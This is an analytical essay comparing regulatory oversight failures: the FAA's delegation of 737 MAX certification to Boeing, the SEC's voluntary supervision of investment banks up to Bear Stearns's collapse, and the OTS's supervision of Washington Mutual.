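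The first version of MCAS worked only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed, needed both a high g-force and a steep angle, and could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. The new version did not need the g-force signal and could tilt the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time, more than four times as far. If the pilots corrected it with the switches on their control wheels, it could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

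Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, but it had planned to make the software sound routine. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they presented MCAS as new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". According to the House committee, they decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing "speed trim" system. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing's lawyers replied in 2020 that its staff had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to regulators and called it new. Both accounts can be true, since the FAA could have known about the software without seeing a reason to examine it closely.

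When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, only part of the FAA knew. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew of the change because it affected their flights in 2016, but they did not tell other offices. Boeing did not update the relevant certification plans or notify the office that oversaw it, whose staff learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need, did not know either. In the same month as the redesign, Boeing asked this group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the group agreed.

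Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep pilot training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. In a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

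Some of Boeing's unit members also had information that the FAA lacked. In 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activations, one member asked whether pilots could cope with them. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that the software broke no rule. Others knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and Boeing had relied on a similar assumption when it rated the failure in normal flight as only "major". The unit members did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to.

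### How the delegated share reached 87%

As of 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The Special Committee puts the early share at 35 of 93 plans, or 38%.

Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* notes that the tasks delegated to Boeing by 2016 included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS. The FAA had originally kept the approval of MCAS for itself and delegated it late in the process. The Special Committee found the late delegation reassuring because the FAA had by then spent several years reviewing the flight controls, but much of that review concerned the weaker version of MCAS.

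The widely reported 87% figure was not unusual. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The figure also counts a plan for a cabin fitting the same as one for the flight controls, so it would still have been 87% if the FAA had kept approval of MCAS and delegated a minor item instead.

### The inspector general's 2021 report

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published its main findings in February 2021. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old designs, and its staff did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA also had no effective way to focus its oversight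 of Boeing's unit on the greatest risks.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not list MCAS as one, so FAA engineers did not concentrate on it. They began to ask detailed questions in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

The inspector general made 14 recommendations, including better guidance on new systems and pilots' reaction times, a process for manufacturers to report changes in their safety assessments, and a review of conflicts of interest among unit members. The FAA accepted all 14 but set deadlines for most of them between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Two were still open in mid-2026, including an update of the rule on certifying changes to an existing aircraft, a rule that had shaped the review of the MAX from the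 beginning.

### Pressure on Boeing's unit members

In a survey that Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme later told House investigators that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

The inspector general found documented cases in which Boeing managers had pressed unit members to approve work without enough time to review it. Some unit members had approved their own designs. World of Aviation quotes the inspector general's warning that this might create "a conflict of duties". The day after the inspector general released the report, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two FAA cases involving alleged pressure on or interference with unit members.

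The pressure also reached the FAA's own staff. The House committee's report says senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protection of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the larger 787. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the result regulatory capture. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service agreed that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

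### The case for delegation

The Special Committee took a much more favourable view than the House committee or the inspector general. The Secretary of Transportation had appointed its five members, all aviation or safety experts, after the second crash. They called delegation "an appropriate and effective tool" and warned that dismantling it could endanger the safety American aviation had achieved. But they wanted the FAA and industry to address undue pressure, and they wanted clearer rules on when unit members could speak directly to FAA specialists.

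The committee's main evidence was the fall in the death rate on American airlines, from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The FAA relied on designees throughout that period, but it appointed them itself for most of those years, so the figures are much weaker evidence about ODA. The figures also exclude all 346 people who died on the MAX, because they were flying on foreign airlines. The committee described its approach as collaborative instead of investigatory, and it did not examine the accidents.

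The practical case for delegation is stronger. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA's entire aviation safety organisation had just over 7,000 people. Even with the money, the agency would have struggled to hire that many experienced aerospace engineers, and many of the best candidates would have been working for the companies it regulates.

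This is a convincing argument against abolishing delegation, but the FAA could have reviewed the riskiest systems itself and delegated the rest. At Elwell's implied cost of $180,000 per person, 100 more engineers would have cost about $18 million and raised the number in the Boeing office from 24 to 124. That would have been too few to check all the work of 1,500 people, but enough to follow a few dozen critical systems from the first design to the last change.

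### Too few staff, too little information or too little independence

The shortage of staff is the easiest explanation to quantify, but more engineers reading the same files might also have missed the danger of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, doubted in 2019 that 24 engineers could both certify Boeing's work and oversee its unit. Yet FAA employees had spent years on the flight controls, and FAA pilots had flown with the stronger version of MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from it.

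A lack of information explains the certification failure better. The joint panel judged that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have opened a formal review of its unusual use of the stabilizer. That review would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise the nose.

Better information did not prevent the second crash. According to Insurance Journal (2020), FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, though the directive did not name MCAS. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019,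 three days after the Ethiopian crash and after most other major regulators had acted. The FAA had the legal power to act sooner, but its managers judged that the directive had reduced the risk enough.

The evidence on independence is less direct. Nobody has shown that fear of their managers kept the unit members who knew about the ten-second test from telling the FAA. Insurance Journal reports that none of the problems with pressure and oversight that the inspector general identified at the time related directly to the MAX. According to the House committee, unit members raised concerns inside Boeing, colleagues explained them away, and no rule required anyone to pass them on to the FAA. Still, the FAA lacked information partly because the people with that information reported to Boeing. Under the older system, an engineer who spoke regularly to an FAA supervisor would have had many chances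 to mention a worrying test.

Additional FAA staff would therefore probably have achieved much more by talking to Boeing's engineers than by reading Boeing's documents.

### The 2020 certification law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, addressed all three problems. It authorised money for more technical staff and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can steer the aircraft without a command from the pilot. It barred the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. To make unit members more independent, the law gave the FAA a say in their appointment, gave them FAA advisers they could contact directly, and allowed fines for interfering with their work.

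The disclosure rules are probably the most valuable part, because they would have covered both the redesign of MCAS and the ten-second test. They still depend on the manufacturer being honest and recognising which facts matter.

The FAA's own tests were also not always independent. The Senate Commerce Committee found that while the FAA was re-examining the MAX, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The plane returned to service in the United States at the end of 2020 with MCAS software that compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each steep-angle event.

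In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that Boeing had changed its unit's reporting lines, which made interference less likely. However, Boeing still employed the unit's members, so managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions.

### The door-plug accident

By the time that panel reported, another accident had drawn attention to Boeing's factories. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's plant in Renton, near Seattle, had opened the plug to repair some rivets. They closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place and left no record of the job. The design was sound, so this was a failure of production, which the FAA oversees mainly through audits.

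DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) shows that the FAA's audits of Boeing and its suppliers could reveal little. FAA rules required at least 54 audits over three years, and inspectors carried out more than 300, but the production problems continued.

FAA inspectors largely decided for themselves what to examine, often choosing areas they already knew. They usually announced their visits and came during the first shift on weekdays, although some assembly work happened only at other times. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant had the most work that needed redoing, but inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed risk there. The FAA's database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so managers could not tell which processes inspectors had not checked.

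Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If inspectors did about 100 audits a year, each covering a different process, they would need 68 years to cover them all. If each audit covered ten processes, they would still need almost seven years. Because inspectors can check so few processes each year, the FAA gains far more from choosing the right audits than from adding a few dozen.

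In the audit, the inspector general made 16 recommendations and found that FAA managers had begun a request to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that investigators were looking into claims that its members were under pressure. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork. He put more inspectors in the factories.

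The FAA also barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX aircraft a month until quality improved. This limit gave Boeing a far stronger financial reason to cooperate than the $12 million it had paid in 2015 to settle 13 earlier cases, and it kept output from growing while the FAA reorganised its inspections. It also required very little supervision, because finished aircraft are easy to count.

### How Boeing regained its authority

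Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but the FAA took back one part of it, the right to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. From then on, government inspectors cleared each of those planes themselves. DOT OIG noted in 2024 that the FAA had set no criteria for returning this right to Boeing.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet standards. Two weeks later the FAA said Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternating weeks.

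The FAA ended this arrangement in July 2026 and let Boeing issue all the certificates. The agency said that it and Boeing had been making similar findings, and that its inspectors could now look for defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 planes a month.

The alternating weeks were a sensible trial, and much better than returning the authority on the basis of promises. But the FAA and Boeing were checking different planes, so similar results do not show that Boeing's inspectors would have caught what the FAA's did. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them. In a harder test, FAA inspectors would recheck, without warning, a random sample of planes that Boeing had already passed, and would keep doing so after the trial. The FAA's plan to move its inspectors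 to earlier stages of production makes sense, since a final check can easily fail to detect that four bolts are missing behind a cabin wall.

Changes to the design have taken longer. On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the certification triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. A December 2022 law requires every MAX to have an additional, calculated source of the angle reading that wrongly activated MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false alarms. Airlines have until October 2029 to fit both, three years after the certification and eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

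## The SEC's supervision of investment banks from 2004 to 2008

In 2004 the SEC began to supervise the five largest American investment banks: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The banks had volunteered for supervision and could leave, so the SEC was in a much weaker position than the FAA, which had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX. In March 2008 Bear Stearns collapsed within a week while meeting the SEC's capital and liquidity requirements, and the SEC closed the programme that September.

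### Why the banks wanted a supervisor

Each of these banks was a holding company with many subsidiaries. The SEC had long regulated their American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. It had no general authority over the parent company or over affiliates that dealt in derivatives or operated abroad. The Federal Reserve supervised the parents of commercial banks, but Congress had not required any agency to supervise the parents of investment banks.

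The pressure to fill this gap came from Europe. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (Report 446-A, 2008) explains that a European Union directive of December 2002 required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator in their home country supervised the whole group. Without such a regulator, an American bank's European business might have to hold extra capital or form a separate European holding company.

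The SEC responded in June 2004 with the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote that year that a broker-dealer could apply for an exemption from the standard capital calculation if its parent consented to supervision of the whole group. The banks therefore got a supervisor that Europe would accept and a capital rule they preferred.

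### Capital, liquidity and staff

The standard rule required a broker to deduct a fixed percentage from the value of each type of security it held. Under the new rule, the bank estimated its risks with its own statistical models. A common measure was value at risk, the loss that a bank expects, with a given probability, not to exceed over a given period.

The parent company also reported its capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a ratio defined by the international Basel standards. The SEC expected at least 10%. Because safe assets count for less than risky ones, a bank can exceed that level and still owe a great deal. Suppose it has $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital. If its models and the Basel rules give the assets an average weight of 25%, they count as $25 billion and the ratio is 12%. Yet the bank's leverage, its total assets divided by its capital, is 33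 to 1, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would wipe out the capital.

The liquidity rule required each bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive a year without unsecured loans. The SEC assumed that secured lending would continue, though perhaps on worse terms, because lenders with good collateral face little risk of loss.

About 13 people monitored the five banks, in teams of three. They mainly met with bank staff and read the banks' filings. Another seven carried out inspections. The SEC put the programme's staff at about 25 when it asked Congress for money to expand to 40. According to their annual reports, the five banks held about $4.3 trillion of assets at the end of their 2007 financial years, or roughly $170 billion for each member of the programme's staff.

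Assets are a crude measure of workload, because supervisors check how a bank controls its risks rather than valuing every holding. But the programme was too small even for that. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, moved responsibility for inspections into the division that ran the programme. Eighteen months later the division had not completed an inspection, and the inspection office had no head.

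The transfer also left no one in charge of following up on earlier findings. The SEC Office of Inspector General reported that the old inspectors and the new office each thought follow-up was the other's job. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before finishing their entry inspections.

The 2004 rule required outside auditors to examine each bank's risk controls, but SEC staff let the banks' internal auditors do it, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees. Staff explained that outside auditors feared legal liability and would agree only to a box-ticking review. That may have been a fair reason, but the change made the SEC more dependent on people the banks paid.

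### What the staff saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five banks and relied heavily on mortgage securities, which pay investors from the repayments on thousands of home loans. Before the SEC admitted Bear to the supervision program in November 2005, its staff knew that the bank's holdings of these securities had been growing for years and had sometimes exceeded its own limits. They discussed the breaches with Bear's risk managers but did not try to limit the holdings. They later told the inspector general that their job was to review whether Bear measured and controlled its exposures properly, not to dictate its business strategy.

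SEC staff also knew that Bear Stearns was highly leveraged, with a ratio of about 33 to 1 before its collapse. In early 2006, staff believed the firm was still trimming its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, when outsiders would look at it. They did not require Bear to reduce its leverage. The programme had no leverage limit, although banking regulators set one for commercial banks.

Staff paid more attention to Bear's risk models and made more progress on them. They noted that Bear had too few risk managers, who sometimes lacked mortgage expertise and sat beside the traders they were meant to check. Key people left at bad times. The inspector general hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor, to examine the staff's files. In 2005 Bear had shown the SEC a list of proposed stress tests, which calculate a bank's losses under hypothetical bad conditions. Most of the tests concerned home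 mortgages. Kyle found no evidence that Bear had run them or discussed them again with the SEC until 2007.

An even clearer warning came in the spring of 2006, when staff examining problems at one of Bear's subsidiaries identified what Kyle considered precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis, the wave of defaults on loans to borrowers with poor credit. The staff did not press Bear to test how it would fare if the subprime market collapsed, or to hold fewer such loans.

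Kyle concluded that Bear needed a review of its mortgage models before the crisis broke out in February 2007, and that this review appeared never to have happened. Staff disagreed, saying that Bear had answered their concerns with action plans and had reviewed its models for mortgage securities between September 2006 and December 2007. Even if staff were right, much of that work could have come too late, because by July 2007 Bear was losing $570 million in a month.

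The part of the SEC that reviews companies' public filings was also slow. Bear filed its annual report on 13 February 2007. The SEC asked on 27 September how much Bear had invested in subprime mortgages. Bear answered on 31 January 2008, after several extensions. The second reviewer finished reading the answer on 2 April, more than two weeks after Bear's sale to a rival.

### Sound figures and a run on the bank

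In June 2007 two hedge funds that Bear Stearns managed collapsed because of subprime losses, and SEC staff began monitoring the bank's capital and liquidity daily. The figures were reassuring. Bear's capital ratio stayed above 10%, and its pool of liquid assets, which the SEC required to be at least $5 billion, grew from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion in early March 2008.

In the week of 10 March, rumours spread that Bear was short of cash. Customers withdrew their money, and lenders refused to renew even short-term loans backed by collateral worth more than the loan. By the evening of Thursday 13 March, only about $2 billion of the pool was left. The Federal Reserve provided emergency money through JPMorgan Chase the next day, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear.

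Bear's capital ratio had looked sound partly because it depended on asset values that were becoming doubtful. Many mortgage securities had stopped trading, so Bear had to estimate their worth, and lenders had good reason to distrust its estimates. Kyle also thought Bear might have held too little capital against its loan to one of the failed hedge funds, because the collateral was hard to sell and any further loss would fall on Bear. SEC staff maintained that Bear's treatment of the loan met or exceeded the Basel standards.

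The liquidity figure failed for a simpler reason. The rule assumed that a well-capitalised securities firm with good assets to pledge would not face a run, but that is what destroyed the bank. Sirri (2009), who headed the division that ran the programme, conceded in *Testimony Concerning Lessons Learned in Risk Management Oversight at Federal Financial Regulators* that supervisors had not foreseen such a run. Sirri also told senators that the models for commercial banks made the same assumption.

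Bear had been less confident about secured lending. By November 2006 it had a 60-day forecast of its cash needs that did not assume such lending would always be available, and it was trying to get lenders to commit to loans in advance. SEC staff knew of this effort and thought it had helped Bear through the summer of 2007. They could have taken it as a sign that their own test was too easy and asked the other four banks to do the same, but the SEC tightened the test only after Bear had collapsed.

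### The staff's reply

The division called the draft audit "fundamentally flawed". It complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with staff before preparing his part, that the auditors had not interviewed senior managers, and that they had treated informal notes as settled conclusions. The inspector general replied that his office had communicated with the division weekly and sometimes daily for five months, and had removed one finding after the division commented on the draft. The division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

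Staff argued that Bear collapsed because it ran short of cash, not capital, and that no international standard would have prevented this. They compared their rules to a ten-foot levee hit by a fifteen-foot surge, where the world's standard was eight feet. Their argument has some merit, since the audit did not try to establish why Bear collapsed, and several institutions under other regulators failed or needed rescue that September. But capital and cash are harder to separate than the staff implied, because lenders are more likely to pull their money from a bank that has little capital to absorb its losses.

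Staff also defended the lack of a leverage limit. They said a simple ratio treats a Treasury bond and a risky share as equally dangerous, and encourages banks to move risks off the balance sheet. Both objections are sound, but they do not rule out using a leverage limit alongside a risk-based one, because a bank cannot improve a crude ratio by changing its models.

### Whether the 2004 rule let leverage rise

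Some critics blamed the 2004 rule itself. Lee Pickard, a former head of the same SEC division, argued in *American Banker* in August 2008 that brokers once had to keep their debts below about 12 times their net capital, and that the new rule removed this limit for the five banks.

The staff's answer to Pickard is largely convincing. Since 1975, brokers had been able to choose between a limit on debt and a test that required net capital of at least 2% of what customers owed them. The five banks' brokers, like most large ones, used the 2% test, so the 2004 change did not remove a debt limit on them. The debt limit also applied to the broker, while Bear's 33 to 1 was the ratio for the whole group.

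In July 2009 the GAO drew the same distinction between the rule that restrained brokers and the looser reporting requirements for their parent companies. It also had 1998 figures for four of the five groups, and three of those had leverage ratios of 28 to 1 or more that year, higher than at the end of 2006.

The rule could still have had a smaller effect. According to the SEC's staff, the fixed deduction on each security restrained borrowing under the 2% test, and the 2004 rule replaced many of those deductions with the banks' own models. Sirri denied that this had reduced the brokers' capital, noting that none of them fell below the $5 billion minimum, and said that the American brokers remained solvent throughout the crisis. The better criticism of the SEC is that it could see the finances of each bank's whole group from 2004, saw how high leverage was, and took no action to reduce it.

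### Voluntary and compulsory supervision

Cox (2008) accepted the inspector general's recommendations and announced on 26 September, in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, that the programme was ending. He said the previous six months had shown beyond doubt that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme from the start and that the audits' main findings followed from the SEC's lack of specific legal authority. Voluntary testing of AI models has the same weakness, since a developer can stop taking part.

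Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, rejected this defence. InvestmentNews' *SEC criticized for poor oversight of brokerage firms* quotes him as saying that Congress had given the SEC "all of the authority they needed" to assess the risks of brokers' parent companies. Markey had written the 1990 law that granted this authority. He wrote it after the broker Drexel Burnham Lambert went bankrupt, its parent having withdrawn about $220 million from it in three weeks without the SEC's knowledge.

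That law was compulsory, and the SEC used it badly. It required 146 brokers to report on their parents and affiliates, but a companion audit, the SEC Office of Inspector General's report 446-B (2008), found that one full-time specialist and one part-time accountant ran the programme. The two reviewed six brokers' filings in detail. Nearly a third of the firms failed to file what the rules required, and the SEC did not make them comply. The rules were still the "temporary" ones of 1992, although the inspector general had first recommended finalising them six years before the audit.

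Markey overstated the case, because the right to collect reports did not include the right to set a parent company's capital. But the audit shows that compulsory powers would have achieved little with only two people to use them.

### What more staff or more power could have changed

More staff would have completed the inspections, followed up old findings and perhaps forced an earlier review of Bear's mortgage models. They might also have noticed that Bear's own cash planning was more cautious than the SEC's. But the existing staff had already found the mortgage concentration, the leverage and the weak risk management. At perhaps $200,000 each, the 15 extra people the SEC requested in 2008 would have cost about $3 million a year, so they would have been worth hiring even for a small chance of preventing the collapse.

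Legal power mattered too, but the SEC never tested the limits of its own. Its staff told the inspector general that they had always had broad authority to make a bank raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. Kyle found no evidence that the staff had formally required or informally pressed Bear to raise capital before March 2008. Bear could have left the programme to avoid such an order, but it would have faced the European restrictions again, and its lenders would have wanted to know why. The SEC therefore had a good deal of bargaining power in 2006, when the bank was profitable.

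By 2008 the SEC's lack of powers was a more serious problem. It could not lend to a bank during a run, as the Federal Reserve could, or take over a failing parent company and wind it down in an orderly way. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC demanded that the other four banks hold more liquidity, and Federal Reserve examiners joined its reviews. Lehman still went bankrupt on 15 September. Citigroup needed a government rescue that November, although its parent company had been under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision throughout.

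The shortage of staff therefore explains a modest part of the failure at Bear, and the lack of legal power explains more, mainly in the final months. Much of the rest came from supervisors who recognised the risks but treated a capital ratio above 10% as a reason not to intervene. The best time to order Bear to raise capital was before the summer of 2007, while investors still valued it highly. Its shares closed at $158 on 25 April that year, and JPMorgan eventually paid $10 a share for the bank.

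## The Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had enough staff and legal power to supervise Washington Mutual (WaMu), the largest American savings bank, unlike the SEC at Bear Stearns, which had too few people and uncertain authority. OTS examiners spent up to 31,500 hours a year on WaMu and recorded 545 findings between 2003 and 2008. The agency could have ordered WaMu to change its lending but never did, and it rated the bank "fundamentally sound" until losses began. WaMu failed on 25 September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

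### Fees and the choice of regulator

Congress created the OTS in 1989, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which had to keep most of their assets in mortgages. The OTS was part of the Treasury Department, but thrifts funded it through twice-yearly fees, which totaled $267 million in 2008. Washington Mutual paid at least $30 million a year, between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

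Examining WaMu cost the OTS far less than WaMu paid in fees. The 31,500 hours equal the work of about 17 full-time examiners, which would have cost $3.4 million at perhaps $200,000 each. Even if the true cost was three times as high, most of WaMu's fees went toward supervising other thrifts and covering the agency's overheads. The OTS would have had to make deep cuts if WaMu had left.

WaMu could leave the OTS by changing its charter, the licence that determined who supervised it. A thrift charter put a bank under the OTS, and a national charter under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which was also funded by fees. A bank with a state charter answered to its state's regulator and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS in 2007. *Inconsistent Regulators*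 (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) attributes the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of a risky mortgage called the option ARM.

Supporters of letting banks choose their regulator argue that competition makes regulators drop unnecessary rules and lets banks escape a tyrannical regulator. Critics, including Arthur Burns when he chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, have warned that regulators will compete by being lax. The risk is greatest when regulators collect fees from the firms they oversee and those firms can choose their regulator. Drug companies also pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews their products, but they cannot take an application to a rival agency.

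### WaMu's riskier loans

In the mid-2000s, WaMu decided to make fewer ordinary fixed-rate mortgages and more high-risk ones because the high-risk loans were more profitable. In April 2006, its managers told the board that WaMu earned about 1.5% of a loan's value when it sold a subprime mortgage and 1.09% on an option ARM, but only 0.19% on a fixed-rate loan.

An option ARM let the borrower choose each month between a full payment, the interest alone, or a minimum that often did not cover the interest. WaMu added the unpaid interest to the debt. After five years, or sooner if the debt grew too large, the borrower had to start making full payments, which WaMu expected to be 60% higher on average. At the end of 2007, balances were growing on 84% of its option ARMs by value. The loans still looked profitable because accounting rules let WaMu count the unpaid interest as income, which came to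 $1.42 billion in 2007.

WaMu also checked its borrowers poorly. The *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General, found that about 73% of WaMu's option ARMs and half of its subprime loans were "stated income" loans, for which borrowers wrote down their income without proving it. WaMu got much of its business through outside brokers because closing a loan through them cost about a third as much as closing one through its own staff. In 2007, 14 WaMu employees oversaw more than 34,000 brokers.

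### What the examiners found

OTS examiners saw most of this. In 2003 and 2004 they called WaMu's checks on home loans less than satisfactory, and in 2004 they blamed a sales culture focused on market share. In 2005 they warned that "the current market environment is masking potentially higher credit risk". By 2006 they thought the checks on ordinary mortgages had improved, but those on subprime loans had not.

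Bank examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The letters stand for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. WaMu's overall rating stayed at 2 from 2001 until February 2008. The FDIC rated WaMu separately on an internal scale from A (low concern) to E (serious concern).

| Examination | OTS hours | OTS findings | OTS overall rating | FDIC internal rating |
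|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 2 | B |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 2 | B, then B/C |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 2 | B/C |
| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 2 | B/C |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 2 | B/C, then C |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 3, then 4 | D, then E |

The hours the OTS spent examining WaMu rose by 77% between 2003 and 2007, although the agency had been shrinking. *The Second S&L Scandal*, by the Center for Responsible Lending, a group that campaigns against abusive lending, reports that the OTS cut its staff by a quarter between 2001 and 2004. The extra hours did not produce tougher examinations. In the examination that began in January 2007, months before the mortgage market collapsed, examiners issued only one "criticism", their most serious kind of finding.

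Examiners told the inspectors general that they could hardly have lowered the rating for asset quality while WaMu was making money and borrowers were paying. Under the OTS's own guidance, profits and low recent losses were not enough if a thrift was taking large credit risks. WaMu's profits were an especially poor guide because they included interest that borrowers had not paid.

The OTS also relied on WaMu to track whether it had fixed its faults. The inspectors general looked at eight reports from WaMu's tracking system and found examiners' signatures on only three. They then asked about 39 criticisms that still appeared open. The OTS could show that WaMu had dealt with 16 of them, but for half of those its only evidence was handwritten notes. The agency introduced its own tracking system in October 2007 but did not fully use it for WaMu. Its managers knew of no other thrift for which this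 was true.

When examiners found serious problems in a business line, WaMu would often replace the manager and ask the OTS to give the new one a chance. The bank could delay for years this way without anyone openly refusing to comply.

### Enforcement in 2008

OTS policy called for formal action, such as an order enforceable in court, when a thrift failed to correct problems as it had promised. In October 2007 the agency issued a formal order over WaMu's controls against money laundering, but it never issued one over the lending that threatened the bank's survival.

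WaMu lost about $1 billion in each of the next two quarters. In February 2008 the OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3 and asked its board to pass a resolution promising improvements. WaMu's own regulatory relations officer drafted the resolution. Two OTS regional managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but the regional director approved it. The resolution dealt mainly with raising cash or selling the bank.

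A new investor group put $7 billion into WaMu's parent company in April, and much of that went to the bank. WaMu still lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter. In June the OTS told the bank's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, that it would require a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct every outstanding finding. Killinger pressed for delay. WaMu also asked the OTS to drop a planned outside review of its board, and the OTS agreed, although its examiners had criticised the board for years. The two sides signed the memorandum on 7 September, 18 days before the bank failed.

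In its 2008 examination report, the OTS eventually told WaMu to stop making mortgages without proof of income. From 2005 to 2007, while examiners were repeating their warnings, WaMu made almost $618 billion of home loans. The inspectors general conceded that nobody can know whether intervening sooner would have saved the bank. Earlier action would at least have reduced the number of bad loans.

The law required regulators to restrict a bank automatically once its capital fell below set levels, but WaMu, like Bear Stearns, met its capital requirement to the end. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September, depositors withdrew $16.7 billion from WaMu in eight days. The OTS closed the bank, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion.

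### The dispute with the FDIC

The FDIC had far more to lose from WaMu's failure than the OTS did. In 2008, the FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to exhaust the deposit insurance fund. JPMorgan's purchase spared the fund any loss.

Until 2005 the FDIC directly supervised a smaller WaMu bank in Seattle, and its examiners often helped the OTS. WaMu then merged that bank into its main one. After that, the FDIC had one examiner assigned to WaMu and needed the OTS's permission to send more. To get permission under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that WaMu posed a heightened risk. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how large the risk was.

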